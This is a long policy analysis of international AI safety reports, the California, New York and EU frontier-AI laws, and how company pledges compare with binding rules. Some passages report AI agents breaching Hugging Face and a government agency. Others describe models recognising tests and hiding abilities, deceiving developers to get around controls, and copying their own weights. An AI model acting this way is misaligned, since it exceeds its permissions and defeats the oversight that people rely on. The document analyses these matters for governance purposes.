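The Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI both describe an "evidence dilemma". According to the Safety Report, a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage. The UN panel puts more weight on the second danger, warning on its page for the *Preliminary Report* that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act on it has passed. The panel cites the Safety Report for the idea, so the two groups did not reach it independently.

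Evidence is slow to emerge partly because developers hold most of it and decide what government testers see. Models also sometimes memorise the answers to published tests, and they now score almost perfectly on many tests, which can therefore no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Researchers can solve these two testing problems by keeping their questions secret and writing harder ones, though this is expensive.

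Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which is more worrying. If they do, repeating the same kind of test will not reveal an ability the model hides, so a government that waits for better evidence may wait a long time without getting any. Researchers are trying to look inside models for signs of deception, but this requires deeper access than companies usually give.

Researchers learned something important from the Hugging Face breach, which did relatively little damage. Until then, they had mostly seen such behaviour in laboratories. By contrast, the first clear evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons could be an outbreak.

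The dilemma can also be abused, because someone who accepts that evidence always comes too late can justify almost any restriction by describing a bad enough disaster. This is roughly Michael Kratsios's complaint about "speculative risks". Two kinds of measure avoid this problem. The first produces evidence whatever the danger turns out to be, such as independent testing or a duty to report serious incidents. The EU will impose such a reporting duty on providers of high-risk systems. The second sets in advance what a government or company will do if a test gives a certain result, so governments can debate the threshold calmly before anyone stands to gain or lose money from the answer. The shared thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul would have done this.

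### The case for recommending nothing

Neither group of scientists recommends policies. Bengio defended this when he and Ressa launched the UN report. He said recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized", which would damage its ability to present the evidence. Ressa said the approach made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

The UN panel's own membership is the best argument for them. Forty people from rival states agreed on a text within weeks, and Ressa said that the differences between nations had not been the hardest part. She described the findings as the minimum that all 40 members accepted, so a government cannot easily dismiss them as the opinion of one camp. (The panel's disclaimer is a little weaker and claims a broad consensus in which no member has to endorse every point.)

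Reporters at the launch were unconvinced. One asked what concrete commitment the panel would push for. Another, from Al Jazeera, noted that Washington had just withdrawn and restored two Anthropic models, and asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine models before release. According to the United Nations transcript, Ressa admitted that declining to answer "may sound like a cop-out". A finance minister with little time would probably have sided with the reporter, because she can learn from the report that safeguards lag behind capabilities, but not which safeguard to fund first.

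The line between evidence and advice is also less clear than the chairs suggest. Their panel writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems, and that agentic AI "demands action". It calls a UN-based platform a promising place for governments, scientists and developers to talk, although the panel is itself a UN body with a secretariat from a UN office. A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence. The UN does not review or approve the findings, which is a real protection but does not stop members from favouring the institution that appointed them.

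Writers can also steer readers by what they leave out. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the first Safety Report for dealing mainly with technical methods in its section on reducing risk. An official who reads that technical safeguards are limited, but reads little about liability, inspection or how organisations use AI, may conclude that only engineers can reduce the risks. The 2026 edition partly addresses this with sections on companies' risk management and on making society more resilient.

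In practice the advice comes from other people, or from the same people in another role, which works well enough as long as somebody gives it. Guterres said "do not wait" when he presented the UN report. Days later, at the first Global Dialogue, he named red lines as one of his four priorities, IISD reported. Bengio, speaking as a researcher and not as chair, told Transformer for *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest, because each wants the others to follow some rules.

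### Who used the reports

Diplomats' use of the reports is the easiest to see. Participants in a July 2026 discussion that Brookings helped to organise thought that governments in different forums were converging on a common list of AI risks, partly because of the two reports. Several said that the UN report had widened the UN's discussions, which had centred on building capacity in poorer countries, to include safety and security. The participants work on AI governance and were describing their own field, but they were in a position to notice the change.

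People who worked on the Safety Report also helped write policy documents. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, who contributed to the 2026 edition, were lead writers of the policy report commissioned by California's governor. All three would probably have held the same views without the Safety Report, so their roles show how its evidence could reach legislators but not that it made the difference.

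In late September 2026, within days of the panel's brief, more than 20 countries signed an open letter at the General Assembly. They said that AI must remain under human control and called on members to "explore creating an international institution" to govern it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. The brief may have influenced the signatories, but they had many other reasons to sign. That same week, for example, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of his government's agencies.

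Governments have also used the reports selectively. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, wrote a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report in which he called safety and security "critical priorities" and praised evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments. Less than three weeks later he announced the endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration, which left all of this out. Bengio had not expected a treaty from that summit, and India needed a text that nearly 90 countries would sign. But if the minister who introduced the report could not get its main subject into his own summit's declaration, others probably found the report easy to ignore.

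Chinese state media looked for signs of approval in the same edition. China Daily highlighted its mentions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework and of the voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies, but the article also quoted Bengio's warning about the pace of AI.

The United States went further and declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed at the launch. Its commerce department had been named in the 2025 edition, and American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 one. Nobody has explained the decision. It did little harm to the science, since Americans still wrote and reviewed much of the text, but it matters politically because the government of the country with most of the frontier developers no longer shares responsibility for the findings.

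Some governments also get advice from their own institutes, such as the British institute's letter to Andy Burnham. Officials briefed confidentially on an unreleased model have less need for a public report based on published studies. Most governments have no such institute, so an international report may be the best evidence they can get.

### Slowness and overlap

Both series come out quickly by academic standards. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence from before December 2025 and published in early February. The UN panel used figures up to May and published on 1 July. The IPCC takes several years over each round of its climate reports.

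AI changes faster than that schedule allows for. If the length of task that an agent can complete doubles every seven months, a figure that was right at the report's evidence cutoff will be about a third of the true value a year later. If it doubles every four months, the figure will be an eighth of the true value. The report's judgements can also go out of date. In February it listed AI that speeds up AI research as one of several possibilities for the years to 2030. By late November the directors of the British institute thought that self-improving AI had come a lot closer.

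Shorter reports are the obvious way to reduce delays, and both teams now publish them. The brief on the Hugging Face breach took about two months, which is quick for a panel of 40 people on several continents. It was published as an unedited advance version, and the panel had to rely heavily on what OpenAI disclosed. An investigator with a legal right to the company's records could have checked OpenAI's account, as air accident investigators do with airlines.

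The complaint that the UN panel duplicates the Safety Report is fairer than it was. The Safety Report narrowed its scope to leave the broader social questions to the UN, but the UN panel then covered biological risks, hacking and loss of control in its first report. The panel devoted its first brief to loss of control, which is central to the Safety Report. Besides Bengio, three other members of the UN panel have also advised on the Safety Report. Agreement between the two groups is therefore stronger evidence than one group's opinion, but weaker than agreement between two independent groups.

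The Safety Report and the UN panel are still both worth keeping. A government that was not at Bletchley has little stake in a report that Britain helps to run, but it had a vote in the assembly that created the UN panel. Two American scientists sit on that panel even though the US government has stopped backing the Safety Report. Neither is secure on its own, because the panel has a three-year mandate and the Safety Report depends on the goodwill of its sponsoring governments.

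The UN panel's next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. The panel also plans a brief on whether the instruments for governing AI work. If the panel can measure that, governments will have better evidence for choosing between a pledge and a law than they have had since 2023.

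## Which national reports changed the law

Governments have also commissioned reports that recommend policies, which the scientific panels' reports do not. Of five prominent ones, California's 2025 report had the clearest effect, because a state law on frontier AI took much of its structure and some of its wording from it. The US Congress acted on parts of a 2021 commission's advice, mainly by funding chip factories, and ignored a 2024 report that proposed limits on AI training. The British and Indian reports recommended little that would require a statute, and India's advised against passing one.

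| Report | Who ordered it | Who wrote it | Main advice | What became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final Report of the National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | US Congress | 15 commissioners, chaired by Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | Spend far more on AI research and chipmaking; make the armed forces ready for AI by 2025 | Chip subsidies and a smaller tax credit than it wanted |
| *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI*, March 2024 | US State Department | Gladstone AI, a small consultancy | Cap the computing power used in training; license developers | Nothing |
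| *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, January 2025 | British technology secretary | Matt Clifford, a technology investor | More public computing power, faster planning for data centres, wider use of AI in government | Very little; ministers could do most of it without Parliament |
| *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, June 2025 | Governor of California | Academics from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment | Transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting, outside evaluation | Senate Bill 53, September 2025 |
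| *India AI Governance Guidelines*, November 2025 | India's IT ministry | A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras | No new AI law for now; use existing laws and voluntary measures | Nothing, as advised |

### Advice to Washington

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in a 2018 defence act, and members of Congress picked most of the commissioners, who included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission attached draft legislation to its proposals, so a congressional aide could copy a clause straight into a bill. Congress also passes a defence act every year, so the proposals could be added to a bill that was certain to pass.

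The commission's biggest apparent success was on chips, but it strengthened a campaign that was already succeeding. It warned that America depended on factories in Taiwan, and in July 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with $39 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing. Senators had introduced the original chip bill in June 2020, nine months before the commission's final report, and Congress had authorised the subsidies by January 2021. The 2020 bill also included the 40% tax credit for chip factories that the commission proposed, though Congress eventually settled on 25%. The commission got less where it had fewer allies. Congress did not pass its proposals for a technology council led by the vice-president and an academy to train digital staff for the government.

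Gladstone AI's report had no such route into law. The State Department hired the company in late 2022. The company spoke to more than 200 people and recommended that Congress ban the training of any model that used more than a set amount of computing power. A new federal agency would choose the limit, which the company suggested could be just above the amount used to train the leading models of the time. Between that limit and a lower one, developers would need the government's permission to train and release a model.

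The Gladstone report carried a disclaimer that its views were not the government's, and the State Department, which conducts foreign policy, cannot regulate companies at home. Congress passed no law like the one the report proposed. The main federal rule at the time came from an order by President Biden that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ computing operations, and Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. In November 2026, Amodei called for a law to block the training of poorly protected models. His proposal is similar to Gladstone's licensing idea, though there is no evidence that he took it from the report.

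### Britain and India

Peter Kyle commissioned the British plan soon after Labour won the July 2024 general election. Clifford, who wrote it, had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, but the plan focused on growth. He made 50 recommendations, and on the day he published them the government said it would take all of them forward.

That is a higher acceptance rate than any of the other reports achieved, but it is little evidence of legal change, because ministers could order most of what Clifford wanted themselves. This included a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030 and "growth zones" where data centres would get planning permission and electricity faster. One recommendation that clearly needed Parliament was looser copyright rules for training AI. Musicians and writers opposed this, and Parliament left it out of the data act it passed in June 2025.

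The effect of India's guidelines is harder to judge because Ravindran's committee advised against new legislation, which the government might not have passed anyway. The committee argued that existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer rights already cover most harms, and that the government should fill any gaps with narrow amendments. It also proposed a coordinating group of officials and a national database of AI incidents. In February 2026 the government followed the committee's preferred method by amending existing rules to require online platforms to label AI-generated content. But ministers had published the draft amendment in October 2025, before the guidelines came out, so they would probably have legislated this way without the committee.

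### The veto of Senate Bill 1047

California's report began with a failed bill, Senate Bill 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the developers.

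The legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that targeting only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." But he first wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

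The criticism about size was reasonable, although Newsom did not propose another way to decide which models to cover. He also had political reasons to veto the bill. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 165 industry opponents had lobbied against it.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other researchers would help the state develop AI guardrails, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court who was then head of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank.

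### From the report to a new bill

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) neither endorsed nor opposed any bill. It offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", meaning that the state should rely on developers' knowledge of their own models but give outsiders the means to check developers' claims. As a warning, it cited tobacco and oil companies, which knew from their own research that their products were dangerous while the public was misled.

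The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also answered Newsom's demand for evidence by recommending that policymakers use simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, as well as harms that have already happened. It argued that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. This mattered because a strict demand for observed harm would have ruled out any law on catastrophic risk.

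Meanwhile, Wiener had put forward a new bill, Senate Bill 53. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), the February 2025 version was mostly about whistleblowers, which disappointed supporters of the old bill. The experts published a draft report on 18 March and received more than 60 comments. The state Senate passed Wiener's bill by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, and the experts published their final report on 17 June.

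Three weeks later Wiener rewrote the bill. Encode AI (2025), one of the advocacy groups that sponsored it, said in a press release that the amendments of 9 July codified the experts' recommendations. Wiener told a committee that the new text had been published "with the working group recommendations incorporated", according to a transcript from the news site CalMatters. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, a year to the day after the veto.

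### The recommendations beside the clauses

The full text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), makes it possible to compare the two documents point by point.

| Subject | What the report advised | What Senate Bill 53 requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices and testing | Publish risks, safeguards and the results of tests before release | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments with each new model | Taken up |
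| Training data and effects after release | Publish where data comes from and how people use the models | Nothing (an earlier state law covers training data) | Left out |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of dangers that break no law; weigh up covering contractors | Protection for employees in safety roles who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act | Taken up, then narrowed |
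| Incident reporting | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users; start narrow and let agencies widen it | Developers report within 15 days; the public may report too; four kinds of incident | Taken up, without the power to widen |
| Outside evaluation | Legal protection for independent testers; outside checks on developers' claims | Developers describe how they use outside assessors, if they use any | Mostly left out |
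| Which developers to cover | Avoid thresholds based on company size; never use training compute alone; update often | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue; annual advice on updates | Partly against the advice |

The **transparency** proposals survived best. A large developer's framework has to cover ten subjects, such as how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law makes much of what companies had promised in Seoul mandatory, including following their own frameworks. It also covers models that a company uses only internally. Developers send summaries of the risks from that use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public does not see them.

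The gap in the law concerns what happens after a model is released. Bommasani and colleagues cited an index in which the major developers scored 15% on average for openness about their models' effects on society, the worst result of any area. They suggested that companies hosting models could publish regular figures on how the models are used, but the law contains no similar provision.

**Whistleblower protection** shrank in the last two weeks before the vote. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis of the text of 2 September, described protection for employees and contractors. The text of 5 September removed contractors and limited most of the new protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Other staff can still rely on an older California law if they report a breach of the act itself.

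The experts wrote that protecting contractors and other outsiders as well might bring more accountability but would also cost more, and they left the choice to legislators. The Public Press, which investigated the change, wrote incorrectly that they had recommended the broader coverage. The law protects a safety employee who has good reason to believe that the company's activities pose a substantial danger, even if nobody has died, so the newspaper also overstates how late a warning must come. The danger must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

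**Incident reporting** follows the report's design closely, but late amendments made the definition very narrow. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident now require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so it would probably count only as the fourth kind, and even that is debatable. The experts had recommended starting with a tight definition and letting agencies expand it as they learned. Under the law, no agency can add a kind of incident, though the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of the models and developers covered.

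California's law falls furthest short of the report on outside evaluation. Bommasani and colleagues called such evaluation "essential", because developers cannot fully understand the risks of their own models and have a commercial interest in the results. Companies' terms of service often forbid independent safety research, so the experts pointed to a "safe harbor" that would protect researchers who test models in good faith. The law includes no such protection. The bill had required independent audits from 2030, which went further than the report's specific proposals, but legislators deleted that requirement on 5 September.

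The law's thresholds are odd, because Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill for focusing on the most expensive models. The bill he signed covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues. The experts had cautioned against judging developers by company size, since small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted that passage to the legislature. Their criticism is partly fair, but a smaller developer above the compute threshold still has to publish basic information, report incidents and respect whistleblower protections.

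### How much the report caused

In California the report's influence is unusually easy to trace, because legislators copied several of its principles almost word for word into the findings that open the law. The report lists "Whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key tools of transparency. The law has the same sentence without "third-party evaluations". The report also names three practical tests for a good threshold: how early developers can know that they are covered, how easily anyone can measure the threshold, and whether outsiders can verify it. The law lists all three as matters for the Department of Technology to consider.

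Copied wording shows that legislators used the report, but not that they would have passed a weaker law, or none, without it. Wiener's earlier Senate Bill 1047 already included safety protocols, audits, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. Leading companies were already publishing frameworks. Anthropic, which supported the new bill, wrote that it "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

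The report probably mattered most to the governor. He had rejected one bill for lacking an empirical basis, and the experts he chose then supplied that basis. Wiener could present the new bill as the governor's own policy, which made another veto awkward. The report also helped set the bill's limits. Senate Bill 1047 would have banned dangerous releases, whereas its successor asks developers to explain how they make release decisions. *Unfinished Business* (2025), by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, says only that the bill "attempts to implement some of those recommendations".

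The late cuts had other causes. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) for the 5 September text lists thirteen recent amendments, most of which reduced duties or penalties. A committee heard that the final round came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties, according to a CalMatters transcript. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. Wiener said he could not recall the reasons for the changes. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to committees but no direct communication with his office, which might explain them.

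The three leaders of the expert group gave the law a measured welcome, saying that it "moves us towards" their principles, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). (Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies it regulates.)

The approach also spread to states that had not ordered the report. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), whose writers include Cuéllar and Scott Singer from the California report, credits Senate Bill 53 with inspiring both. That may overstate the bill's influence, because the 2025 report noted that both states were already considering such bills. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul did try at one point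 to replace the legislature's bill with text taken almost entirely from California's, but its sponsors kept some stronger provisions.

### Why some reports reached the statute book

In both American cases where a report led to law, the legislature was already considering a bill. The chip bill was nine months old when the National Security Commission reported, and Wiener's bill had passed one chamber by the time the report that informed it came out. Legislators could add the reports' advice to a text that already had a sponsor, a committee and a date for a vote. Gladstone's proposals required a new agency and a new criminal offence, and a member of Congress would have had to draft the legislation for both.

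The person who ordered the report also has to be able to act on it. Newsom could sign or veto bills, Congress could legislate, and Kyle could spend money, but the State Department had none of these powers over American developers. This advantage is partly an illusion, because officials with power tend to choose authors whose advice they expect to like. A high rate of adoption may therefore reflect how a government chose its experts.

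Who paid for a measure mattered more than how much it cost. The chip subsidies ran to tens of billions of dollars, but taxpayers paid for them and chip companies lobbied for them. Senate Bill 53 cost the state perhaps a few million dollars a year and required large developers to do roughly what they had said they were already doing. Measures that would have imposed new costs on companies, such as compulsory audits, were dropped. Gladstone's proposed cap on training would have cost companies the most, and it was not adopted.

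Timing also helped California. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft six months before the final vote and the finished report three months before it, in the middle of the legislative session. They noted that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto, citing Anthropic's new safeguards and OpenAI's expectation that its models would soon be able to help novices create biological threats.

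### California's second report

Newsom has since ordered another report, which will test these explanations. In September 2026, after AI agents had attacked companies and governments, he signed an executive order asking experts how to strengthen the law. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that he also signed two bills that month, which set up a framework and a public register for independent AI auditors. The bills restored some of what Senate Bill 53 had lost a year earlier, though a register does not require anyone to hire an auditor.

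California's Government Operations Agency wrote the new report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with four outside advisers. One adviser, Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield, had reviewed a draft of the first report. The agency and its advisers want the state to set minimum safety standards and to require testing by licensed auditors at every stage of a model's development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They also want to protect contractors and former employees who report dangers, and to cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that state officials, rather than the companies, might assign auditors. A witness from METR had told senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with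 the labs.

The state could also order a company to shut down a model at once, given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect before court review, and the developer could then challenge it (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The state would also gain the power to limit recursive self-improvement.

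Much of this revives the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, which included outside audits and a shutdown capability. The 2025 report did not recommend that the state be able to order a shutdown. The most likely reason for the change is that the attacks of 2026 gave Newsom the kind of evidence he had said was missing. CalMatters notes that he is widely expected to run for president and has presented the proposals as filling a gap left by Trump.

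Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The recommendations therefore have a powerful sponsor, and recent incidents support them. But legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December, and this time turning the advice into law would make companies do expensive things that they don't already do. AVERI, an auditing organisation, was worried about the delay and urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

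## How the promises compare with binding regulation

California's Senate Bill 53 makes it a legal duty to publish a safety framework and follow it, as twenty companies had already promised to do in Seoul. New York has adopted nearly the same rules. Neither state law includes the hardest part of the Seoul pledge, the promise to stop if the company cannot make a model safe enough. The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws, because the European Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Enforcement has barely started. By early December 2026 the Commission had sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened a case against either, and California had sued OpenAI less than three weeks earlier.

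### The same duty in a pledge and three laws

| | Seoul pledge | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California, Senate Bill 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Framework due by February 2025 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who is covered | The 20 companies that signed | Any company offering a model with systemic risk in the EU | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million; lighter duties for smaller ones | As in California, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
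| Trigger | A model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones | Training above 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer shows there is no systemic risk | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Training above 10²⁶ operations |
| Disclosure | Framework to the public, more detail to trusted outsiders | Framework and model reports to the AI Office; a public summary where that helps to reduce risk | Framework and risk summaries to the public; summaries of risks from internal use to the state | As in California, plus a filing on ownership every two years |
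| Duty to stop | Yes, if risks stay above the company's own thresholds | Yes under the code, if risks are unacceptable; the Commission can also order a withdrawal | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Who checks | Nobody | The Commission's AI Office | The attorney general; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
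| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |

The state columns follow the texts in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

The California and New York laws set their computing thresholds ten times higher than the EU does, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations can bring its developer under the EU's rules for the riskiest models but under neither American law. Both American laws do count the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by moving work to those later stages.

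Both state laws also have an enforcement gap. A developer with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a basic report on the model and tell the state about critical incidents. But the penalty clauses name only large developers, so neither sets a fine if this smaller company ignores those duties.

The state laws rely on the public reading what companies publish, while the EU relies more on its own officials, which makes some companies hard to judge from outside. The French company Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so by June 2026. But it has signed the EU code, which calls for a framework that the AI Office can read and the public may never see, so Mistral may have written one. It has still broken its Seoul pledge, because it promised to publish the framework.

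### What the laws add to the pledge

Unlike the Seoul commitments, California's law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It also bars large frontier developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. These bans are the law's clearest addition to the commitments, though ordinary consumer law already covered some of this.

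xAI's handling of Grok 4, which exceeded limits that the company then removed from its framework, shows what the law would change. Suppose Senate Bill 53 had been in force and the draft had been xAI's official framework. The company would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model, keep within its own limits, and explain within 30 days why it had removed them. Failing to do any of these could have cost it up to $1 million.

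The law would not have stopped xAI from removing the limits. A developer may rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. The Seoul commitments also allowed for changes, saying that approaches "may evolve", and the law adds a deadline for publishing them. In February 2026, two months after the law took effect, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without breaking the law.

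In December 2025 Anthropic also separated its legal duties from its ambitions, publishing a compliance framework for California and saying that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. This makes sense for a company that wants to promise more than the law requires without giving the attorney general more grounds to sue. The ban on misleading statements still applies to the voluntary policy's statements about managing catastrophic risk.

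Neither state sets a minimum standard of safety. California requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. New York's wording is stricter, and its new office may add reporting requirements without new legislation. But a company could comply in either state with a thorough description of weak precautions. It must consider its test results when deciding whether to release a model, but it may release the model even if the results are poor.

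Companies pledged in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below their thresholds. Legislators in California and New York wrote the pledge's documentation provisions into law but left out this commitment, so the pledge is stricter than the statutes on this point.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own frameworks say. The EU's code of practice explains how to do this. METR quotes its passage on thresholds, which requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This last condition is useful because a company has to describe a more dangerous model before building one. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases, whereas California only requires a company to say how far it involved any.

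The United States turned company promises into law almost unchanged, adding deadlines and a modest fine. The EU added substantive obligations and an authority with the power to check compliance.

### Incidents that the laws would catch

No company promised at the Seoul summit to report accidents by a deadline, so any law that requires this goes further than the companies' promises. How much further depends on how the law defines an incident.

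New York copied California's narrow definition, most of which requires actual harm, so New York's shorter deadline doesn't apply to events outside that definition. Whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face meets it would be as debatable in New York as in California.

The EU code would cover more incidents. It includes serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company, and calls for a first report within five days, or two days for an attack on critical infrastructure. The harder question in Europe is whether the rules cover a model that its developer was still testing.

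The public will learn little from any of these reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals each year from January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid, but outsiders will still depend on a developer's own disclosure, as they did with Hugging Face.

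### What a breach would cost

The EU's maximum, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) sets it out, is the higher of €15 million or 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover. Take a company with a turnover of $20 billion, and keep everything in dollars for simplicity. Three per cent of $20 billion is $600 million. (The €15 million figure matters only for companies that turn over less than €500 million.)

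If the same company released a model in the United States without a risk summary, broke its own framework and failed to report an incident, it would face penalties for three violations. In California these would total at most $3 million, or $1 million each. In New York, if the company had no earlier violations, they would total at most $7 million, with up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others.

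The company takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes and $600 million in 11 days. California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach the EU's figure. California's penalty clause does not specify how to count violations. The attorney general might argue that each missing document or each day is a separate violation, but a judge would have to agree.

Late amendments in California cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. New York made the same cut for a first violation and lowered the maximum for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

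California's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to deter a company on its own. If launching a week early, before finishing a risk assessment, would bring in an extra $50 million, the company could pay the fine and keep $49 million. The lawsuit would hurt it more than the fine, since the state could demand internal documents and customers would hear about the case. The law would then be working through reputation, as the pledges were meant to.

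The EU figure is also a maximum. The Commission has to set a fine in proportion to the breach, and the EU's courts can reduce or cancel it. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026), the Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, or withdraw or recall it. A large developer would probably fear a fine less than losing the European market for a few months.

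### Binding rules elsewhere

South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit, has its own law, the AI Basic Act, in effect since 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and set up a system for managing safety incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which the hypothetical company above would earn in less than a minute. The government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

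China's rules are stricter than any in the West in one respect, because many companies need official clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. The rules mainly cover content, including political content, and do not apply to models that companies use only internally.

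China nevertheless offers a useful comparison between pledges and law. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax were among the first companies to get chatbots through the state's regulatory process, in August 2023. By the end of 2025, neither had published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. The two tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that a law would have produced a good safety framework. It does suggest that the companies could complete paperwork when the regulator could keep their products off the market.

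The Council of Europe's convention has the widest potential reach but the least force. It takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and it was still not in force in March 2026. Governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each country may choose whether to apply the convention's terms directly to private companies or to address companies' activities by other means. A country could therefore ratify the convention and still have no rule that materially affects frontier developers.

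### The first months of enforcement in Brussels

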